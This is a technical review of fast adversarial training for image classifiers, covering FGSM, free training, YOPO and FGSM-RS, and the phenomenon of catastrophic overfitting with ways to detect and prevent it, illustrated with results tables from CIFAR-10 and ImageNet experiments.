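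The 2016 network shows gradient masking without label leaking. Its training attack never used the true label, and its accuracy under that attack stayed below its clean accuracy, yet the iterative attack defeated it. Tramèr and colleagues found similar evidence on MNIST. They used the predicted class in FGSM training to prevent label leaking, and the single-step attack still became almost useless against several of the networks.

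In the earlier two-class example of label leaking, the gradient pointed towards a damaging perturbation, but FGSM stepped past it. In the cubic example, the gradient points away from the damaging perturbation, and no step of any length along it raises the loss by more than 0.03.

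## Free and fast adversarial training

The ImageNet recipe of 2016 had a simpler predecessor. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on a loss that gives equal weight to a clean image and its FGSM version:

$$\tilde L(\theta, x, y) = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.5 .$$

The value 0.5 was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not explore others.

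### The MNIST results of 2014

Training with this loss reduced a maxout network's error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs. Goodfellow and colleagues used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on clean ones was changing too little to be useful.

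Adversarial training reduced the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%. The trained network misclassified slightly more of the FGSM images made on the original network, 19.6%, which is an early hint of gradient masking. The basic iterative method would have been a stricter test, but it appeared two years later.

The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the weight gradient does not include the effect of weight changes on the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations that vary smoothly with the weights, such as the scaled raw gradient. These regularized the model much less, perhaps because the resulting images were easier to classify.

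### Why multi-step training took over

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at a large perturbation budget overfitted to the FGSM images, did poorly on clean ones and had no robustness to PGD. At smaller budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept about half its accuracy under PGD, and multi-step training became standard.

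But it was slow. Training that network took about four days on one graphics processor, according to Shafahi and colleagues. Taking fewer steps saves time but can make the network much less robust. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained MNIST networks with 5, 10 and 40 steps of PGD. Under a 40-step attack, the network trained with 5 steps classified 42.4% of images correctly, compared with 77.0% for 10 steps and 96.6% for 40.

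### Free adversarial training

In PGD training, each attack step takes a backward pass that is used only to change the image. Shafahi and colleagues' free adversarial training also computes the weight gradient in that pass, and updates both the weights and the perturbation. Since each pass allows only one attack step, the method trains on each batch $m$ times in a row. It divides the number of epochs, $N$, by $m$ to keep the total number of passes the same.

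```
δ = 0
repeat for N/m epochs:
    for each batch (x, y):
        repeat m times:
            run one forward and one backward pass at x + δ
            g_θ = weight gradient;  g_x = input gradient
            θ = θ − learning rate · g_θ
            δ = δ + ε · sign(g_x)
            clip each value of δ to [−ε, ε]
```

Both gradients are computed with the weights from before the update, so each perturbation is one update out of date when the network trains on it. The perturbation also carries over to the next batch, which contains different images, so only $m-1$ of the $m$ replays use a perturbation computed for the image itself. *SORA* links this carry-over to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images.

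Suppose ordinary training takes 200 epochs. With $m = 8$, free training goes through the data 25 times and makes eight forward-backward passes on each batch, so it also takes 200 passes per image. Single-step training for 200 epochs would take 400 passes per image, and PGD-7 training would take 1,600. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues measured 780 minutes for ordinary training, 785 for free training with $m = 8$, and 5,418 for PGD-7 training.

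The table gives their results. Each cell lists accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under PGD with 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% / 0.0% | 76.0% / 0.1% |
| Free, $m = 2$ | 91.5% / 33.9% | 71.2% / 36.3% |
| Free, $m = 4$ | 87.8% / 41.2% | 64.4% / 43.4% |
| Free, $m = 6$ | not reported | 60.6% / 41.9% |
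| Free, $m = 8$ | 86.0% / 46.8% | 58.1% / 40.0% |
| Free, $m = 10$ | 83.9% / 46.3% | not reported |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% / 45.8% | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, eight replays gave about the same robustness as PGD-7 training. On CIFAR-100, they gave higher accuracy than PGD-7 training on both clean images (62.1% against 59.9%) and attacked images (25.9% against 22.8%). Each ImageNet run took less than 50 hours on one workstation with four GPUs.

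More replays mean fewer passes through the data, so training is less varied and the network may forget earlier batches while it repeats the current one. Clean accuracy falls steadily as $m$ grows. On ImageNet, robust accuracy also falls once $m$ exceeds 4. To separate the effect of replay from that of the attack, Shafahi and colleagues also trained CIFAR networks with replay on clean images alone. Accuracy dropped little at small values of $m$ but drastically at large ones. Even at $m = 16$, though, clean accuracy was higher than after PGD-7 training, so replay doesn't account for all of the loss in the table.

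Free training produced less accurate models than multi-step training on ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with PGD-2 had 64.1% accuracy on clean images and 36.3% under a 100-step attack. With free training at $m = 4$, the figures were 60.2% and 31.8%. PGD-2 training took 3.5 times as long, and Shafahi and colleagues call its results only slightly better. They point out that free training nearly closes the gap with a larger network, ResNet-152. But ResNet-152 takes about 2.4 times as long to train as ResNet-50, which uses up most of the time saved.

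Sharing a backward pass can also cause problems with batch normalization. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which trains on clean and attacked images together, reports that directly reusing the gradients made training unstable. It also reports that when the same batch is used for attack and training, batch normalization can leak information between images, which the network can exploit. Free training is still used, however. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it for adversarial training, and *SORA* runs it as a baseline with eight replays and ten epochs.

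### YOPO: attack steps through the first layer only

Zhang and colleagues made the attack steps themselves cheaper. Write $h$ for the output of the network's first layer. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = J^\top p, \qquad p = \nabla_h L,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the input values. Computing $p$ takes a pass through the whole network, but $J$ involves only the first layer. Their method, YOPO (short for "you only propagate once"), reuses each $p$ for several attack steps. YOPO-$m$-$n$ processes a batch as follows:

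1. Run a full forward and backward pass at the current perturbed images to get $p$.
2. Keep $p$ fixed and take $n$ attack steps, recomputing only the first layer.
3. Do this $m$ times, and add up the weight gradients at the $m$ sets of perturbed images.
4. Update the weights once, using the sum.

YOPO-5-3 thus takes 15 attack steps with five full passes, whereas PGD-10 training needs 11 full passes for ten steps. The 15 steps are of lower quality because $p$ goes out of date as the image changes between full passes. If the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, $J$ doesn't change either, so the $n$ steps all point the same way and amount to one longer step.

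With $n = 1$, YOPO is almost the same as free training, except that free training updates the weights after every replay. Zhang and colleagues warn that using momentum with these updates would accumulate gradients over repeats of one batch instead of over different batches, which would make overfitting a serious problem.

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34, at a budget of 8/255:

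| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 233 |
| PGD-10 | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |

PGD-10 took 5.7 times as long as YOPO-5-3, partly because Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for 105 epochs and YOPO for 40. Per epoch, PGD-10 took 2.2 times as long, which matches the ratio of its 11 passes to YOPO's five. Their tests with TRADES give a fairer comparison because every run lasted 105 epochs. In those tests, YOPO cut training time from 633 minutes to 259, and accuracy under PGD rose slightly, from 44.5% to 46.1%.

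Free training can match YOPO's robustness. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same kind of network, the same batch size and ten replays, and got 48.03% against YOPO's 47.98%.

### FGSM from a random start

Every attack step in free training is an FGSM step, yet free training gives robustness to PGD and plain FGSM training often does not. Wong and colleagues noticed that free training starts each step from an earlier perturbation instead of from the clean image. They saw little reason why a perturbation made for one batch should suit the next, so they guessed that any nonzero start would help. Their method, FGSM-RS, starts from a random one:

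```
1  draw each value of δ uniformly from [−ε, ε]
2  g = input gradient of the loss at x + δ
3  δ = δ + 1.25 ε · sign(g)
4  clip each value of δ to [−ε, ε]
5  update the weights, using the weight gradient at x + δ
```

Line 1 picks a random point in the box, and line 2 computes the attack's only gradient there. Line 3 takes a step longer than the budget, 10/255 for a budget of 8/255. Line 4 projects the result back onto the box, and line 5 trains on it. Each batch takes two forward-backward passes, compared with one per replay in free training.

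With a red value of 100 and a budget $\epsilon$ of 8 pixel units, the random start lies between 92 and 108. If the gradient is positive, a step of 10 units ($1.25\epsilon$) moves a start of 94 to 104, which is within the allowed range. A start of 103 moves to 113, and the projection brings it back to 108. Over all possible starts, the value ends at the edge of the range 62.5% of the time, and its average change from 100 in the direction of the gradient is $0.86\epsilon$. A step of $\epsilon$ would lower these figures to 50% and $0.75\epsilon$, while a step of $2\epsilon$ would always reach the edge.

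Wong and colleagues tested several starting points and step sizes on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Start | Step size | Clean | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
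| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The two zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting. A random start with a moderate step avoided it here but doesn't always. Zhao and colleagues' FGSM-RS network, for example, collapsed on CIFAR-100.

Wong and colleagues suggest that training works only if the perturbations span the whole box. A full FGSM step from the clean image changes each pixel by only 0 or $\pm\epsilon$, as do the two half-steps of R+FGSM. On MNIST, training with R+FGSM gave an average accuracy of 34.6% under PGD over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Training with a uniform random start and a full step gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

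The results of starting from the previous batch's perturbation are a problem for this explanation. If the first perturbation is zero, as in free training, the first step changes every value by $\pm\epsilon$. Each later step either pushes a value further out, where clipping holds it at $\pm\epsilon$, or brings it back to 0. Values in between appear only through clipping to the valid pixel range. Yet the network trained this way reached 42.4%, and free training does as well as FGSM-RS, so spanning the box may help but can't be necessary.

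Because single-step training had often produced gradient masking, Wong and colleagues also checked FGSM-RS without relying on an attack. They used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimization method, to calculate the robustness of small MNIST networks. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, they verified that 96.8% of test images were safe from any perturbation for the FGSM-RS network, and 96.7% for a PGD-trained one. The calculation would have taken too long for larger networks or at 0.3, the budget used in training. Under a PGD attack at 0.3, the FGSM-RS network had 88.8% accuracy and the PGD-trained network had 89.9%.

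### What the attack saved and what the schedule saved

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 in 6 minutes, and an ImageNet network to 43% at 2/255 in 12 hours. They put the earlier times for free training at 10 and 50 hours. Besides the single-step attack, they used general methods for shortening training:

- A cyclic learning rate rises in a straight line from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. CIFAR-10 networks can then converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds.
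- Half-precision arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers for much of the computation, which recent graphics processors handle faster.
- Early stopping ends training when accuracy under five-step PGD on one training batch suddenly drops. It is mainly a safeguard. With FGSM from the clean image, it gave a network with 38.9% robust accuracy instead of 0.0%, but the fast FGSM-RS runs did not need it.

Wong and colleagues took the learning rate schedule and the half-precision arithmetic from DAWNBench, a competition in fast, low-cost training. Both work with any training attack, so they also applied them to free and PGD-7 training. The table gives the time each method took to reach 45% on CIFAR-10, with the original versions timed on the same hardware. For free training, each replay of the data counts as one epoch.

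| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, $m = 8$, original | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, fast schedule and half precision | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, $m = 8$, fast schedule and half precision | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM-RS, fast schedule and half precision | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Training time fell by a factor of about 780 from the original PGD-7 to FGSM-RS. PGD-7 training became 284 times faster with the same attack, because it needed about a twentieth as many epochs and each took about a fourteenth of the time. Half precision explains only part of the speedup per epoch, because the original versions also trained a different network.

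Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM-RS contributed the remaining factor of 2.8. An FGSM-RS epoch took about a quarter as long, as expected from two passes per batch instead of eight, but the method needed 15 epochs instead of 10. FGSM-RS was also 2.8 times as fast as free training. Each of its epochs took almost twice as long, but it needed only 15 epochs instead of 80. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained every method for 100 epochs on the same network, and PGD training took 3.7 times as long as FGSM-RS.

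The time each method takes to reach 45% also doesn't show how much further it can go. In longer runs with the fast schedule, PGD-7 reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, free training reached 46.2% in 21 minutes, and FGSM-RS reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. Wong and colleagues say FGSM-RS is as effective as PGD training. It does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, but it was 4.6 points below Wong and colleagues' own PGD-7 run.

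On ImageNet, half precision cut free training from 52.2 hours to 38.8 hours and FGSM-RS training from 14.6 hours to 12.1 hours. The rest of the difference comes from the schedule. FGSM-RS ran for 15 epochs with two passes each, starting with smaller images, while free training ran for the equivalent of 92 epochs with one pass each. At 2/255, the two networks were almost equally robust (43.4% and 43.3%), but the FGSM-RS network had lower clean accuracy (60.9% against 64.4%).

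The training method still mattered, because free training did not adapt well to the short schedule. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, Wong and colleagues ran free training with three replays and as much computation as FGSM-RS. Free training reached at most 27.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.2% for FGSM-RS and 31.1% for free training on its original schedule. They had not tuned the short schedule for free training and caution that it might do better with more epochs.

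## What catastrophic overfitting is

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden failure during single-step adversarial training. Within about an epoch, three things happen together:

1. Accuracy under multi-step PGD falls to near zero.
2. Accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.
3. Accuracy on clean images does not fall.

In a typical case from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its test accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one.

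*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) clearly shows the third sign in a similar run. Over 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

A low PGD score alone does not identify catastrophic overfitting, because a constant classifier, which gives every image the same class, also does badly under PGD. Unlike a network with catastrophic overfitting, a constant classifier does just as badly under FGSM and on clean images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to increase the perturbation budget gradually to keep training on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, from producing a constant classifier.

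### Discovery and early stopping

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure during FGSM training in which a reasonably robust network loses all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues identified it by plotting the error under both FGSM and PGD throughout training, and gave it its name. They suggested that it explained the failures of FGSM training that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. Those failures had made the method look as if it had never worked, because testing a finished network does not show whether it was robust earlier in training.

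The drop is so large that a small test is enough to detect it, so their early-stopping rule only runs five-step PGD on one training batch after each epoch. With a batch of 128 images and a true accuracy of 40%, the sampling error is about four percentage points. That is too large for comparing two good networks, but small enough to detect a fall to zero.

The table shows what the rule saved in two kinds of run at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 50-step PGD.

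| Training | Full run | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% / 0.0% | 71.1% / 38.9% |
| FGSM-RS with a step of 16/255 | 86.1% / 0.0% | 70.9% / 40.4% |

Early stopping gives worse results than a run that does not collapse, such as FGSM-RS with a step of 10/255, which reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under PGD. The stopped runs ended after 64% and 73% of the full training time, so they missed the final epochs, when the learning rate falls to zero. This may explain much of their low clean accuracy. Early stopping also does much worse than PGD-10 training at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% accuracy under PGD from FGSM-RS with early stopping and 30.7% from PGD-10 training.

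Choosing the best checkpoint after training has a similar effect and can hide a collapse in a results table. Pan and Yao select checkpoints by validation accuracy under PGD-10. In their benchmark, plain FGSM training scores 37.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, although Pan saw it collapse in all three runs he tracked under the same protocol.

### How it differs from related failures

In catastrophic overfitting, a network overfits to the attack used in training instead of the training images. Its accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, while its clean test accuracy can improve. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones.

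Robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter brought to attention in 2020, is a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images as training continues, while accuracy on attacked *training* images keeps rising. It also affects multi-step training. To check whether it was related to catastrophic overfitting, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for longer with GradAlign, their method for preventing catastrophic overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting did not occur in up to 200 epochs, but robustness on test images still got slightly worse after the first 30. They concluded that the two problems need separate remedies.

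Label leaking can accompany a collapse, as in the networks that He and colleagues tested with random labels, but it can also be mild and harmless, as in the MNIST network of 2014. A network can also end up with almost no robustness to multi-step attacks when its training attacks don't use true labels, as happened with the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on least-likely-class steps.

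That ImageNet network shows gradient masking, which is a state a network can be in. Catastrophic overfitting is the event during training that puts a previously robust network into that state. Kurakin and colleagues tested their network after training, so we cannot tell from their figures whether it lost its robustness during training or never had any.

Pan describes masking as the end state of a collapse. Once the training attack stops working, the network is effectively training on clean images, which fits the high clean accuracy of collapsed networks. Without its safeguard, Pan's training method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. Those two runs ended with about 92% clean accuracy, compared with about 80% for the other two. Unusually high clean accuracy in an adversarially trained network is therefore a reason to suspect collapse.

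### What brings it on

The perturbation budget has the clearest effect. The table lists the budgets at which training was stable and those at which it collapsed. Caltech256 is a set of photographs of everyday objects.

| Network and data | Training | Stable | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | up to 6/255 | 8/255 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS | up to 9/255 | 10/255 |
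| ResNet-50, ImageNet | FGSM | 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 | none of those tested |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | FGSM-RS | 2/255 and 4/255 | 6/255 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | FGSM | not reported | 8/255 |

The Caltech256 result comes from Zhao and Bagchi, the stable FGSM-RS runs on ImageNet from Wong and colleagues, and the other results from Andriushchenko and Flammarion. On SVHN, single-step and multi-step training gave similar robustness only up to 4/255, compared with 6/255 on CIFAR-10, so the threshold depends on the dataset.

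On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a random start allows training with larger budgets without collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

**Step size.** With FGSM-RS at a budget of 8/255, Wong and colleagues found that steps above 11/255 led to collapse.

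The number of epochs and the learning rate schedule both affect the risk of catastrophic overfitting, but no number of epochs is always safe. Plain FGSM collapsed around epoch 23 of 30 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run and at epochs 19 to 21 of 100 in Pan's three runs. FGSM-RS worked at 8/255 in 30 epochs but was erratic in Pan and Yao's 100-epoch benchmark. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 43.1% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, while most methods had a standard deviation of less than one point. This suggests that some FGSM-RS runs failed.

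Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in small, shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it at a perturbation size of 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. It happened around epoch 6 and followed the same pattern as in ResNet-18.

Two runs with identical settings can end differently by chance. Only two of Pan's four runs collapsed, for example. Thresholds estimated from a few runs are therefore uncertain. If none of five runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 45%, by a one-sided 95% bound. For four runs, the bound is 53%.

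Catastrophic overfitting can also occur under L2 budgets and in multi-step training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* describes it as more common under L∞ budgets than under L2. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, free training and PGD-2 also collapsed, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM. PGD-2 was robust at 8/255 but needed GradAlign to avoid collapse at 16/255. He et al. found that training with more steps could also fail if each step was large.

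Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a Swin vision transformer on Caltech256 with FGSM. Training was stable at budgets below 24/255 when they updated only the bias terms, which are constants added inside each layer, and below 16/255 when they trained small added modules called adapters. Both limits are much higher than that of the ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same data. But the transformer was already robust before fine-tuning, and most of its weights stayed fixed, so the comparison does not show that transformers resist collapse. Zhao and Bagchi describe collapse as a major problem for FGSM training from scratch, whatever the architecture.

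### Detecting a collapse

The training loss and the accuracy under FGSM do not reveal a collapse, because they look as good after it as before, or better. Detecting it requires a stronger attack, and Pan found that three steps were not enough. As accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. Three such steps can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from where it starts, less than the budget of 8/255. Pan also suggests that short attacks stall in flat regions of the loss, while longer ones get through to the decision boundary.

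Yet Wong and colleagues detected their collapses with an attack of only five steps. The number of steps needed probably depends on the step size and on how poorly the gradients guide the attack. Even long attacks can overestimate robustness. On the two runs of Pan's method that collapsed, accuracy was still about 25% under PGD with 50 steps, but 7.5% under AutoAttack.

Low numerical precision can also hide catastrophic overfitting, because rounding errors in the gradients can make a network look more robust than it is. For this reason, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained in half precision but always tested in single precision.

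Running FGSM at several budgets is a useful additional test for catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* tested a collapsed network that had been trained at 8/255 and found that its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at some budgets, such as 2/255, but stayed high at others, such as 6/255. For a robust network, a smaller budget should not make the attack more damaging. The test is fast because the sign of the gradient at the clean image is the same for every budget, so the program needs to compute it only once.

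To decide from a log whether a run collapsed, Pan uses three conditions:

- Validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch.
- It stays below 10% for the next three epochs.
- Validation accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

Anyone can apply this rule to a saved training log, but it would miss every collapse at large perturbation budgets or on hard datasets where robust accuracy starts below 30%. A network with 25% accuracy under PGD, for example, cannot lose 30 points.

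An alarm during training must react to a smaller drop. Over 600 epochs of healthy runs with Pan's method, validation accuracy under PGD-10 was never more than 6.5 points below its previous best, while in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse he observed, it was at least 9.6 points below. He set the alarm at 8 points, although other training methods may need a different threshold. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a less reliable warning, because gaps of 15 points also occur in healthy runs. Measures of how well input gradients agree can react earlier. In one run tracked in *SORA*, they began to fall about 50 batches before the two accuracies visibly separated.

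Validation tests can also miss a collapse. One of Pan's collapsed networks kept 59.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10, while its test accuracy under PGD-50 was 25.6%. Pan concludes that the network had memorized the validation distribution. But the two figures come from attacks of different lengths, so ten steps may have been too few. A finished network therefore needs a test with AutoAttack, even if its validation curve shows no collapse.

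### When accuracy falls and then recovers

Suppose a run's accuracy under PGD-10 is 45%, 3%, 30% and 44% in four successive epochs, while its FGSM accuracy stays above 50% and its clean accuracy does not fall. All three signs are present in the second epoch, but this is not a collapse under Pan's rule because accuracy under PGD does not stay below 10%.

Pan saw a case like this in one of four CIFAR-10 runs. His program resets the weights to their running average when the 8-point alarm goes off. In that run, the alarm went off several times, and accuracy recovered after each reset. The network finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as in the three runs without an alarm. Pan counts all four runs as free of catastrophic overfitting.

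He then repeated that run with the alarm set at 10 points. The two runs were identical through epoch 18, but the second reset came one epoch later and did not prevent the collapse. The network ended with 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the first dip was the start of a collapse that the earlier reset had interrupted.

Spontaneous recovery is less common. According to *SORA*, most single-step methods cannot regain robustness once they have lost it. Recovery also may not last. Zhao and colleagues found that a network trained with a limit on the size of its weights could relapse at any point. Reporting temporary collapses separately from the final network's robustness is therefore more informative, because a rule that counts only lasting collapses would make a method that repeatedly fails and recovers look as stable as one that never fails.

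## Catastrophic overfitting explained by loss of local linearity

FGSM is guaranteed to be a strong attack only while the local linearity error is small. Several studies explain that catastrophic overfitting occurs when the loss becomes highly nonlinear inside the box during training. The single step then stops being a good attack, and the model continues to train on harmless perturbations. This is the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues had described.

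The studies below ask how a network that was robust a few batches earlier gets there, and each proposes a way to stop it.

### Gradients that stop agreeing

Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point of its box:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\right], \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{U}[-\epsilon, \epsilon].$$

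The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the box and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. In their ResNet-18, trained with FGSM at 8/255, the alignment was 0.85 before training and 0.95 just before the collapse in epoch 23, then fell to 0.05 within that epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time.

They also proved a result that helps explain why FGSM training begins well. In a very wide network with one convolutional layer and random initial weights, the alignment is at least 0.5 for any budget, and close to 1 for the small budgets used in practice.

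In the small network, which had a single layer of four filters, one filter turned into a variant of the Laplace filter during the collapse. The Laplace filter is an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. This filter and the weights leading out of it then grew much larger than the others. Setting the filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse.

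A noise-sensitive filter reduces alignment because of the ReLU. Each patch of the image feeds a unit that contributes to the input gradient only when its output is positive. On clean images, most outputs of the Laplace-like filter were negative, but a little random noise made nearly half of them positive. Suppose this were the only filter and all its outgoing weights had the same size. If 2% of the units are on for the clean image, and these stay on when noise switches the total to 50%, the cosine is

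$$\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.5}} = 0.2 .$$

Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find a filter responsible for catastrophic overfitting in deep networks. He et al. later found something close to one, a first-layer channel that a collapsed ResNet18 needed to classify FGSM images correctly.

### GradAlign

The remedy that follows from these measurements is to penalize misalignment directly. GradAlign keeps plain FGSM as the attack and trains on

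$$L(x + \delta_F) + \lambda\left[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\right],$$

where $\delta_F$ is the FGSM perturbation, $\eta$ is a random point of the box and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike LLR, it needs no search for the point where the linear approximation is worst. It also ignores the size of the gradients, which CURE penalizes along with their direction.

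The penalty contains input gradients, so the weight update has to differentiate through them, a procedure called double backpropagation. This makes training take about three times as long as FGSM training. With the penalty, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on CIFAR-10 without a collapse at every budget up to 16/255, and also at 24/255 and 32/255. Unlike early stopping, this method matched the clean accuracy of PGD-10 training.

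### Shorter steps that fool the network

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) examines the points between the clean image and the end of the FGSM step. After a collapse, the network often classifies both ends correctly but misclassifies points between them, as in the two-class example of label leaking. The paper calls this decision boundary distortion.

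The distortion is defined over the images that the network classifies correctly both when clean and after the full step. It is the share of these images for which some shorter step in the same direction causes an error, and it was estimated by checking 100 points along each step.

In a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run with FGSM-RS, distortion appeared in epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 collapsed. The distortion disappeared around epoch 45, and accuracy recovered. A second collapse began around epoch 71 and was permanent. During this collapse, the average size of the PGD perturbations shrank, as one would expect if the damaging points now lay closer to the image. The squared length of the input gradient also rose to about 35 times its earlier value. Networks trained with PGD-2 or TRADES never showed distortion.

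Kim and colleagues concluded that the fixed length of the step causes the problem and that its direction is still useful. Their method therefore chooses a length for each image:

1. Compute the FGSM-RS perturbation $\delta$.
2. Run the network at $c$ evenly spaced points along it, from $\delta/c$ to $\delta$.
3. Train at the first point that the network misclassifies, or at the end of the step if it gets all of them right.

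The extra points need only forward passes, so with $c = 3$ the method costs about 1.5 times as much as FGSM training.

It reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD on training images but did much worse on new ones. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) measured 33.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 1.9% at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 test images, with clean accuracy around 90% at both sizes. One likely reason is that the rule picks the weakest perturbation that fools the network. An image close to the boundary gets a tiny perturbation, so training on it does little to move the boundary further away.

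Other work supports the observation behind the method. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* plots the same distorted interval in an FGSM-trained network and finds none in a network trained with its own linearity penalty. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) suggests that training with large steps may lower the loss only near the edge of the box, while the loss further inside rises. In its FGSM-RS experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 grouped by the size of their input gradients, the subsets with large gradients collapsed first as the step size increased. To prevent this, it sets each image's step size according to that image's gradient. This finding is consistent with the linearity explanation but does not follow from it, because a large gradient does not by itself mean that the loss is strongly curved.

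### Does a random start help by shrinking the perturbation?

Any explanation of the collapse has to account for why FGSM-RS avoids it at budgets where plain FGSM fails. Wong and colleagues thought that training perturbations need to span the whole box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every perturbation in PGD-10 training onto a corner of the box. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Interior perturbations are therefore unnecessary, at least when the training attack takes many steps.

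They argued instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. With a start drawn uniformly from the box and a step of size $\alpha$, followed by clipping, the expected squared length of the perturbation is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = n\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

For $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, the expected squared length of the perturbation is $0.79\,n\epsilon^2$. At a budget of 8 pixel units, the root-mean-square change per value is therefore 7.1 units instead of 8. Since the error of the linear approximation grows with the squared length, a shorter perturbation should make the single step more accurate.

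If so, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work as well as FGSM-RS, and it did. Under PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 45.4% with the shorter step and 45.6% with FGSM-RS, compared with 36.4% for FGSM with the full step. All three networks were trained with early stopping, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that the shorter step prevents a collapse. In further runs without early stopping, networks trained with smaller steps did stay robust at budgets larger than the step. But a shorter step never reaches the edge of the box, which limits the strength of the training attack.

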